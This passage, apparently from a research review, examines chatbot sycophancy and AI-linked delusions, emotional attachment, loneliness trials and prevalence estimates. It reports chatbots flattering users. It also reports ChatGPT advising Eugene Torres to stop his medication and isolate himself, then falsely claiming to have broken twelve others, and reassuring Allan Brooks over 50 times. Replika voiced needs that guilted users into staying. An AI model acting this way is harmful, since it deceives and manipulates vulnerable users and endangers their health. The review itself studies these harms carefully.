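An example such as 8, 10, 12 is accurate, so the selection of examples misled these people, much as Chandra's model predicts for truthful chatbots. The rise in confidence was small, and the larger effect was that people missed examples that would have made them doubt. More people also dropped out of the random-numbers group before giving a final rating, which could have distorted the comparison. The task took about five minutes, and nobody had anything at stake. A belief about one's own destiny may be harder to shift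 than a guess about numbers, or easier to inflate.

### Two users who had doubts

Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks as users who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued anyway. Both raised their doubts with the chatbot itself.

Torres, a Manhattan accountant, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets until May 2025, when he asked it about the theory that the world is a simulation. The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) reports that he had recently been through a hard breakup and did not know that chatbots flatter their users. He came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he stopped taking his anti-anxiety medication, took more ketamine and cut off his friends and family.

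About five days in, Torres told the chatbot that a message advising him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished. The chatbot called this "the Pattern's hand", and he carried on. He became suspicious when its schemes for raising $20 to renew his subscription failed, and he wrote, "Stop gassing me up and tell me the truth." It replied that it had meant to break him, that it had done the same to 12 other people, and that he was the first to survive and demand reform. Torres believed this story too, though it was even more flattering than the earlier one and gave him a mission to expose the deception.

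Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi and three weeks later believed he could break the encryption that protects the internet. He first asked for a reality check eight hours after his question about pi, and he asked more than 50 times in all. The chatbot reassured him each time, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Throughout the 300 hours of conversation, a line under the chat read "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

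Brooks escaped the false belief by describing his discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chances of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Gemini could judge the claim because Brooks presented all of it in his first message, with none of the earlier praise in the context. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Claude excerpts from the middle of his ChatGPT conversation, both continued the story much as ChatGPT had.

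This fits *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), another extension of the mathematical model, in which a user's belief can settle into either an accurate or a delusional stable state. Small doubts can't move the belief from one state to the other, but sufficiently strong and genuine evidence from outside the conversation can. The user in Chandra's model has no access to such evidence because everything she learns comes from the chatbot. Real users can ask a friend, an expert or a fresh chatbot, and a warning that tells them to do so gives them a way to get outside evidence, which knowledge of sycophancy alone does not.

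Some users notice the flattery and don't mind it. Chandra's team mention interview studies in which one person compared an agreeable chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Another thought the chatbot was manipulating people, "just not in a bad way".

### Who influences whom in real logs

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the loop in the chat logs of the 19 harmed users described in the previous section. They again used a language model to mark messages that endorsed a delusion. It marked 28.6% of the chatbots' messages, nearly twice the share of the users' messages.

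The researchers then fitted a statistical model with four pathways of influence. Each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with time. A pathway's strength sets the size of the effect. Its half-life is the number of turns it takes for the effect to halve, counting only turns by the speaker being influenced.

| Pathway | Strength | Half-life in turns | Change in the odds that the next message is delusional |
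|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 |
| Chatbot to its own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 |

The last column is derived from the other two. It is a better guide than strength alone because the effect has already begun to fade by the next message. Going by strength alone, the user's influence on the chatbot looks more than four times as strong as the chatbot's on the user, but by the next message it is only a little over twice as strong. By the third message, the chatbot's influence is larger.

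A single delusional message has little effect in this model. For a typical user, when neither side has recently sent a delusional message, one from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%. One from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next reply is delusional from about 7% to 21%. These effects accumulate when new delusional messages arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded. After a long unbroken run of delusional messages from both, the chance that the next message is delusional is about 70% for the user and 95% for the chatbot.

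Across all the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest. On average it roughly tripled the odds of a delusional reply, while each of the other pathways raised the odds by 50% or less. Mehta's team compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the first push. The finding complicates the usual focus on sycophancy, because a chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier replies can sustain a delusion even after the user has begun to doubt it. A warning shown to the user does not affect this pathway, because the earlier replies are still in the chatbot's context.

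To test whether the chatbot influenced the user at all, the researchers removed the chatbot-to-user pathway from the model and fitted it again. This one-way version fitted the logs much less well (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). With about 181,000 user messages, even a weak link would be statistically significant, so the result is better evidence that a link exists than that it is strong.

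### Why prediction is not proof of cause

This comparison uses a method called Granger causality. One series "Granger-causes" a second if the past values of both predict the second better than its own past values alone. Mehta and colleagues state that this does not show that the first causes the second.

The order of messages in a chat log can mislead. For example, a man who already suspects that his neighbours are spying on him might ask a chatbot, "Isn't it odd that they're always home?" An annotator would see nothing delusional in the question. If the chatbot responds to the hint by saying that the neighbours may be watching him, and he agrees in his next message, the delusion first appears in the chatbot's reply, although he suspected this before the conversation began. Something outside the conversation, such as a week without sleep, could also push both his messages and the chatbot's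 replies in the same direction.

The annotation may also make the two speakers look more closely linked than they were. The language model was also given the preceding messages, so it might well mark an ambiguous "yes, exactly" as delusional because of the reply before it. The long influence that each speaker seems to have on their own messages could mean only that conversations tend to stay on one topic. The study leaves out replies that refused or corrected a delusion, so it cannot show how well pushback works.

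An experiment could settle the matter by randomly giving some people a chatbot that endorses their delusions, but no ethics board should allow it.

### The view that technology only supplies the content

Psychiatrists have seen delusions about new technology before. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that patients in different decades have believed they were receiving secret messages through the radio, the television and the internet. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* lists delusions about hacked phones, implanted microchips and life as a reality show. Few people think television caused the illness of a patient who heard the newsreader address him. On this view, someone who develops delusions while using a chatbot today would have developed delusions about something else in 1975.

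The best-known cases are compatible with a chatbot feeding a delusion it did not cause. The technology blogger Gruber (2025) objected that the article on Torres offered plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed his delusions but "zero evidence" that it caused them. Brooks was using cannabis, and a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chats saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, though Brooks's own therapist did not consider him psychotic. Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

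Unlike a television, a chatbot answers its user. Carlbring and Andersson grant that conversation may change the risk, because a chatbot can agree with a delusion and build on it. Augustin and colleagues distinguish delusions about a technology from delusions that a person builds with it, and leave open whether the second kind involves a new mechanism or a stronger form of an old one.

Mehta's results are evidence against the strongest version of the rival view, in which the chatbot merely echoes the user and doesn't influence them in return. They are much weaker evidence against a milder version, in which the person would have become ill anyway and the chatbot affected the content, timing or severity of the illness. The study has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. The fitted model also predicts about a 50% chance that the user's next message is delusional after a long run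 of delusional messages from the user alone, compared with about 70% when the chatbot sends delusional messages too.

The dispute limits what a warning can claim. "This chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong" is accurate on either view, but "this chatbot can cause psychosis" goes beyond the evidence.

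## Tell emotional attachment apart from false belief

Emotional attachment and delusion can occur separately, although romance and claims of sentience tended to appear together in the harmed users' chat logs. A person can love a chatbot while knowing exactly what it is, or build a delusion with a chatbot he feels no attachment to. The table gives an invented example of each combination. The bookkeeper and the widow are from the earlier examples of delusion and emotional dependence.

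| | No delusion | Delusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Not attached** | A student has a chatbot check her French homework and then closes the window. | The bookkeeper is certain of his discovery, but he thinks of the chatbot as a clever calculator and would happily switch to another. |
| **Attached** | The widow knows that Tom is software, but she cannot sleep after an update changes his manner. | A man is certain that a company is holding his AI girlfriend captive, and he is planning to free her. |

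The warning "This chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong" is useful to the bookkeeper but does little for the widow, who isn't relying on Tom to be right about anything. She already knows what a label identifying Tom as an AI would say, and repeated reminders may deepen loneliness. A notice that the company can change Tom at any time, or a question about when she last saw her sister, would help her more.

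### Deep attachment without belief in a mind

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to AI for company. Three quarters of them named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion. A statistical method sorted respondents into five groups by the similarity of their answers. The most attached group, 6.5% of the sample, averaged 6.69 out of 7 for feeling in step with the chatbot. The same people averaged 3.94, just under the midpoint, when asked whether it could feel things such as pleasure or fear.

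That average covers only about 30 people and could combine firm believers with firm sceptics. Belief in the chatbot's feelings also tended to rise with attachment, from 1.13 in the least attached group. So closeness does not seem to require belief in a mind, though the two often go together. Interviews also suggest this. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) uses the term "bounded personhood" for users of Replika, a companion app, and ChatGPT who became deeply attached while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities.

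### What a relationship-seeking chatbot does to its users

Surveys can't show whether a chatbot's manner produces attachment or whether people inclined to attachment seek out warm chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) settled part of this question in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, an experiment in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

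The researchers adjusted numbers inside the model to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly, a method similar to the one *Assistant Axis* used to shift models away from the Assistant role. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have emotions and personal experiences, and showed interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths, to conversations about personal matters or British politics, and to a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations.

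The table compares people who had the warm versions with people who had the cold ones. The first four rows use scales from 0 to 100. The last two use standard deviations, so they are comparable to the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small.

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
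| Feeling connected to the chatbot and understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Belief that AI systems really are conscious or have feelings | +4.9 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) | 0.00 (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness and contact with others) | 0.04 (plausible range −0.02 to 0.10) |

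Warmth therefore made people more attached without making them measurably better or worse off. Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting, +0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk's team estimate that the median chatbot released in 2025 sat at about +0.28, already some way towards that peak. Giving the model a memory made little difference to most outcomes.

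Attachment lasted longer than the appeal of the warm versions. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of that growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

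At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. People in a companion study who had talked to the chatbot only once were about half as likely to do so, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Goodbye rates also did not differ significantly overall between the warm and cold versions of the chatbot, so ordinary politeness after a month of contact may explain some of the goodbyes.

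Kirk and colleagues also report that 23.0% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they call a signal of dependency formation. They calculate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal. But the label depends on whether each person's ratings rose or fell over a month, and even a small change counts, so the 23% does not measure how many users become dependent.

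The chatbot manner that builds attachment also shifted beliefs about whether AI is conscious, but only after repeated conversations. Most participants still thought at the end that AI is not conscious, and a shift of five points falls far short of a delusion. Still, the same design choice could contribute to attachment in some people and false belief in others.

### Effects on loneliness

Trials of companionship seem to contradict one another, largely because they compare the chatbot with different things.

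Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, how engaging its voice was, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. None of these differences significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever version they had. This is only a correlation, since someone having a bad month may well talk to a chatbot more. Because no group went without ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether using it at all was good or bad for anyone.

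In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a control, to play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they felt the daily activity affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, though, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.45 or more, so it rules out a large effect but could have missed a small one.

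The paper's best-known finding is that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). The abstract describes this as a possible cause for concern, but the paper's follow-up is more reassuring. The more humanlike people found Replika, the more positive the effects they reported, and a separate questionnaire on social health showed no such link. Some of the word-game players also attributed a mind to the games.

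A third comparison is between a chatbot and another person. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text daily with a supportive chatbot, text with a fellow student they didn't know, or write a brief journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot improved people's mood more than the journal did, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. After two weeks, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely.

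The largest trial also had the worst results for chatbots. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, lowered life satisfaction and led people to eat dinner alone more often. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the trial had 12,365 participants, and those in the chatbot group enjoyed their conversations.

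This is strong evidence of cause, but for a narrower claim than the headlines suggest. A trial with some 6,000 people in each group can detect differences of about 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically clear effect may still be small. The participants also talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Someone who seeks one out late at night, when nobody else is awake, might gain more from it or come to rely on it more. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong brooding or reinforce grievances. Kirk's trial offers a little support for this, because people assigned to personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics (0.06 standard deviations).

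Folk and Dunn's 12-month survey, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia who chose for themselves how much to use chatbots. There were 2,149 participants, of whom 979 answered all four rounds, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one round tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next, four months later, and people whose use had increased then tended to feel more isolated. The second link appeared only when the researchers measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling more disconnected. Folk and Dunn urge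 caution in interpreting these results.

Anyone drafting a warning will want to know which of these results can support the word "causes".

| Claim | Basis | Supports "causes"? |
|---|---|---|
| A warmer chatbot makes its users more attached | Random assignment (Kirk and colleagues) | Yes, over four weeks |
| Daily personal conversations with AI make people lonelier | Random assignment (Fréget and colleagues) | Yes, for people asked to have them |
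| Heavy use makes people lonely or dependent | Correlation (Fang and colleagues; Folk and Dunn) | No; loneliness may come first |
| Seeing a chatbot as humanlike changes a user's human relationships | Correlation (Guingrich and Graziano) | No |
| Attachment leads to delusion | A small shift in beliefs about AI consciousness (Kirk and colleagues) | No |

### Users who feel that the chatbot needs them

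Averages from trials give little information about the minority who get into serious difficulty. In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues looked for these people in 582 Reddit posts about mental health that Replika users wrote between 2017 and 2021. More posts described bad or potentially harmful experiences (218) than good ones (144). The researchers had searched for words such as "depressed", "lonely" and "suicide", so the ratio doesn't describe Replika users in general.

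In unhealthy human relationships, a dependent partner may come to see everything from the other person's side and put that person's needs first. Laestadius and colleagues call this **role-taking**, and they saw it in users who felt that Replika had needs and emotions of its own and that they had a duty to attend to them. People who can't put down their phones don't usually feel such a duty. A user who is role-taking might stay up until three in the morning because the chatbot has said that it gets frightened when she leaves.

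Replika's design encouraged this. The app shared its supposed worries and hopes, and its maker advertised that "it genuinely cares about you". The study traces the harm to several sources, including Replika's apparent demands, its inappropriate replies to people in distress, and the company's changes to the product.

Role-taking makes attachment harder to tell apart from false belief. Guilt about leaving a chatbot alone makes most sense if the user at least half believes that it can suffer, the same belief that drives the misguided altruism discussed earlier. But people cry over characters in novels without being deluded, and a user may feel pressure to stay when a chatbot says "please don't go" while knowing that software produced the words. For these users, an intent disclosure or a behaviour warning ("This character may say that it misses you") would address the problem more directly than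 a notice about sycophancy. The posts date from when Replika combined an early language model with scripted dialogue, so role-taking may be more or less common with today's chatbots.

### When a persona changes or disappears

A company can also harm attached users by taking the chatbot away. The largest example so far is OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o over nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) called GPT-4o "a friend of my heart" and wrote about crying all morning.

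The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag want to be noticed, so the posts show that some users grieved, but not how many or for how long. OpenAI soon brought the model back, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that the company withdrew it again in February 2026.

Users of dedicated companion apps had reacted similarly before. Lai summarises earlier research on the app Soulmate, whose users described its shutdown as a death or a departure. Some tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, as users of spiral personas do with their spores. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users felt the company had in effect killed their partner. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that some Soulmate users reported anxiety and trouble sleeping.

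None of this distress requires a false belief. These people were right that the company had removed something they valued. Lai argues that being given no choice turned private grief into organised protest, which suggests that notice and a period of overlap might reduce the distress. This evidence is also observational, and nobody has tested the idea in an experiment.

### Benefits, and the signs of dependence

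Many users say the bond does them good. Scientific American notes that many people in Laestadius's sample praised Replika for helping them feel less alone, and some preferred it to their friends because it listened without judging. Experiments have also found short-term relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a series of studies in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a single 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot was enough to reduce loneliness, and that a week of daily conversations gave similar results. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a smaller effect.

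These results can be reconciled with the French trial if a conversation eases loneliness for an evening but doesn't give the user more human company. The Sahandi and Banks survey partly fits this reading. Its five groups differed strongly in how far the chatbot satisfied their need for closeness, but only weakly in loneliness. The most attached group was the least lonely, though perhaps people with good social lives find it easier to enjoy a chatbot.

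Kirk's trial gives the best argument that such bonds are often harmless. It used random assignment to raise attachment, and four weeks later the emotional health of the warm and cold groups differed by no more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Harvard's *Got emotional wellness app it may be doing more harm than good* (2025) likewise does not treat attachment as a problem in itself, but says it leaves users vulnerable to grief after updates and to dependence, in which they keep using an app that is hurting them. However, four weeks is a short time, and the averages in Kirk's trial can hide a few people who fared badly.

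To find the dividing line in real conversations, Nguyen and colleagues checked 114 transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users for 14 signs of emotional overreliance. They excluded transcripts that were purely role-play. They also recorded any harm linked to the chatbot in the text, from anger and sadness to a loss of confidence. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but harm appeared in only 10.5%, or 12 conversations. The most common signs were treating the chatbot as a real companion and telling it about one's private life, which people do in nearly any friendship. Claims that the user no longer needed to talk to other people appeared in five transcripts, and compulsive returning in one. Transcripts can't show what happens after the user logs off, so harm may be more common than the count suggests.

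In their account, reliance becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, excludes other people or weakens the user's own judgement. Time spent and strength of feeling are poor guides. The table combines their signs with those from Harvard and Laestadius.

| Common in harmless attachment | Suggests dependence |
|---|---|
| The user looks forward to the conversations | The user keeps going back although the conversations leave her feeling worse |
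| She tells the chatbot private things | She lets it decide whether her own feelings are justified |
| She enjoys its company as well as her friends' | She says that she no longer needs anyone else |
| She is sad when the persona changes | She loses sleep or cannot get through the day |
| She is fond of the character | She stays because she believes that it needs her |

Only the last sign of dependence involves a belief about the chatbot. A person with only the other four signs could read a notice saying that the chatbot makes mistakes and flatters its users, agree with it, and carry on as before.

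## Estimate how many people are harmed and who is at risk

To state how often harm occurs, a warning needs the number of people harmed and the number who could have been. Case reports give only the first number. Hospital records and company counts give both, but they cover different people over different periods.

### Single cases

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis or mania. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could never replace him, but over another sleepless night it also told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was admitted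 to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could talk to her brother. After a week on medication, she no longer had the delusion and went home.

Her delusion returned three months later. By then her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling. She was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the relapse happened largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which counts against the chatbot as the main cause. But Pierre and colleagues read the chat logs from before her first admission and concluded that the chatbot had helped to form the original delusion. She had worked with language models and understood them well, so technical knowledge did not protect her.

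The youngest patient in the published cases is a 13-year-old girl in London. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot from the previous three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked felt the same way, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians, after a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia. She had a history of anxiety and low mood, a family history of mood disorder, and regularly drank energy drinks. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of depression and of mania, a state of abnormally high energy with little sleep.

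Cases like these show that a chatbot can endorse a delusion while a person is becoming ill, and they record the order of events. They can't show how often this happens, because doctors publish unusual cases. They also rarely isolate the chatbot's effect. Both patients had gone without sleep, which can trigger mania by itself. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a third case, in which the clinicians treated chatbot use as one of several contributing factors, not the primary cause.

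### Reports from users and families

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others wrote 90. Clinicians judged that 102 reports (55.1%) clearly described delusions, and in 47 of these (46.1%) the person believed that the AI was conscious. More than half of all the reports mentioned isolation, about a fifth mentioned a hospital admission, and four described a suicide.

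Some of these percentages depend on how the forms were worded. Overall, 5.9% had an earlier psychotic disorder, but the relatives' form had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among users reporting on themselves, the figure was 8.4%, and 54.7% had a psychiatric diagnosis of some kind. The relatives' form did include a direct question about whether the person had called the AI conscious, alive or real, which may partly explain why this belief appears in 45.6% of the relatives' reports and only 16.8% of the users' own. Morrin and colleagues suggest that such gaps also arise because people often fail to recognise their own delusions and because relatives may write in about the worst cases.

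Everyone in the sample already believed that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Their reports are useful for deciding which harms a warning should mention, but 55.1% is a share of complaints and does not measure the risk to an ordinary user.

### Hospital records

Medical records at least cover a known number of patients. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of them, or 0.07% of all the patients searched. The most common potential harm was worsened delusions, with 11 cases (0.02% of all the patients).

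Only about 1 in 430 patients had notes that mentioned a chatbot, though presumably far more use one. The study therefore depends heavily on what staff thought to ask and write down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led it, expects that many more cases went undetected. The study could also have wrongly counted some patients who got worse for another reason and happened to mention ChatGPT.

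The most detailed hospital study comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026. After they removed chance matches and patients without a diagnosis of psychosis, 73 patients remained. Of these, 17 had used AI harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes, and 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use. The other 28, about 1 in 7,700 of all the patients (0.013%), had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to make their psychosis worse.

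Of those 28 patients, 17 (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 people whose chatbot use was harmless and 8 of the 28 who only had delusions about AI. This finding deserves attention even though the groups are small, because few findings in this field have any comparison group. One ordinary explanation is that clinicians take a longer history from people with new symptoms and so hear more about chatbots.

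A person having a first episode of psychosis may already have been unwell. Since 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication, at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients must have had such a history, though some may have started medication because of the episode. In the paper, 24 of the 28 cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That period makes up 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. Growth in chatbot use could account for much of the difference.

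### Young adults at raised risk

People who never see a psychiatrist don't appear in hospital records. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, analysed responses from 952 US adults aged 18 to 25 who were surveyed in July 2025. On a screening questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were, 28% scored in the "elevated risk" group, which is a reason for a clinical interview but not a diagnosis.

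Among those who had used AI, the table compares the two groups.

| Answer | Elevated risk (241 people) | Low risk (605 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Has regarded AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| "AI has shown me how others are trying to control my actions" | 25.3% | 6.1% |
| AI helps explain secret messages meant only for the respondent | 24.1% | 6.9% |

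The gap is large partly because the two questionnaires ask about similar beliefs. A person who says on one that others control her thoughts will probably agree with similar statements about AI on the other. The AI scale was also new, and nobody interviewed the respondents to find out what they meant. One in 14 low-risk young adults agreed that AI helps decode secret messages from the television, but some of them may have read the statement loosely. Agreeing with another item, that AI is an attempt by powerful people to control the world, could simply reflect a political opinion.

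In the survey, people who had never used AI scored 13.05 on the risk questionnaire and people who had used it scored 13.90, a difference well within chance. The survey therefore found no sign that merely using chatbots goes with higher risk, although only 106 people had never used one.

### What the companies count

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is the most quoted figure in this debate. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, which makes 560,000 people. Au Yeung and colleagues reach the same total, but point out that nobody outside OpenAI has validated the estimate and that it does not separate delusions linked to AI from psychosis in general.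 OpenAI also found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people.

Both numbers date from October 2025. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rate for psychosis. Applying the old rate to the new total would give 630,000 people, but the chatbot had changed since October, so there is no good reason to think the rate stayed the same.

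OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false alarms. Because signs of psychosis or mania are rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. In a hypothetical example where 160,000 of the 800 million users truly show these signs, a detector that catches 90% of them would find 144,000. If it also wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 of everyone else, it would add about 400,000 people. The total would be 0.07% of users, but only about a quarter of those flagged would be real cases. OpenAI does not give its error rates with that warning, so the true number could be well below 560,000 (0.07% of 800 million). It could also be higher, since many people with psychosis will not mention it to ChatGPT.

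In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, counting conversations rather than people. They found a severe risk that the user would form distorted beliefs about reality in 0.076% of the conversations, about 1 in 1,300, and signs that this had happened in 0.048%. Distorted beliefs here include conspiracy theories as well as delusions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got more approval than average, so a company that relied on complaints to find these conversations would probably miss many of them.

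### Why the rates cannot be compared

| Source | Rate | Out of | Period | What counts as a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrin and colleagues | 55.1% | 185 reports of harm | August 2025 to February 2026 | A report that clearly describes delusions |
| Aarhus University | 0.07% | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | Notes suggesting any harm to mental health |
| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | 215,712 mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | A psychosis diagnosis, and notes that chatbot use made it worse |
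| OpenAI | 0.07% | Weekly ChatGPT users | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in messages |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% | 1.5 million Claude conversations | A single conversation | Severe risk of distorted beliefs |

Three of the rates are nearly identical by coincidence. The Danish rate is a share of patients over almost three years, OpenAI's is a share of users in a week, and Anthropic's is a share of conversations.

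Estimates depend heavily on the unit counted, even within one company's data. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference. Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges" with these two figures. It is close to the share of messages, but it counts patients in Tennessee, who can't be compared directly with messages to ChatGPT.

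The time period matters even more. A weekly rate of 0.07% would mean an annual rate of 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, but 3.6%, or 29 million people, if different people did each week. The true annual rate must lie between these, and we can't narrow the range from the published figure.

None of these studies gives the rate of psychosis to expect without chatbots either, but textbook figures allow a rough check. About 4 adults in 1,000 have a psychotic disorder in a given year, and about 25 people in 100,000 develop one for the first time. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical, 3.2 million of them would have a psychotic disorder, and 200,000 would have a first episode within the year, even if chatbots had no effect. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 would be reached if about one in six of the 3.2 million showed signs of their disorder in their messages that week, without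 counting anyone with mania. The figure is equally consistent with chatbots making many people worse. It doesn't measure how many people chatbots harm, though the number of people in trouble who talk to ChatGPT is a good reason for OpenAI to handle those conversations well.

### Cause, amplifier or early symptom

The background rate also makes individual cases hard to interpret. If nearly 4,000 ChatGPT users a week would have a first psychotic episode anyway, some of them will have spent the previous month talking to it day and night. When someone has an episode after such heavy use, the chatbot might have caused the illness or worsened one that had already begun, or the heavy use might itself have been an early symptom.

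The evidence that chatbots create new illness is thin. Raters in Morrin's study judged that 44.9% of the reports described a first mental illness, but they agreed poorly on this item (a kappa of 0.35) and relied on short accounts by people without medical training. Bergson's team sorted the 28 Vanderbilt patients by the part the chatbot seemed to play. Only three were "catalyst" cases, in which it brought on symptoms in someone previously healthy. Eighteen were "amplifier" cases, in which it worsened existing symptoms. In six others the AI was the object of the delusion, and one case fitted no category. Seventeen of the patients were in a first episode, so at least 14 first-episode patients fell outside the catalyst category.

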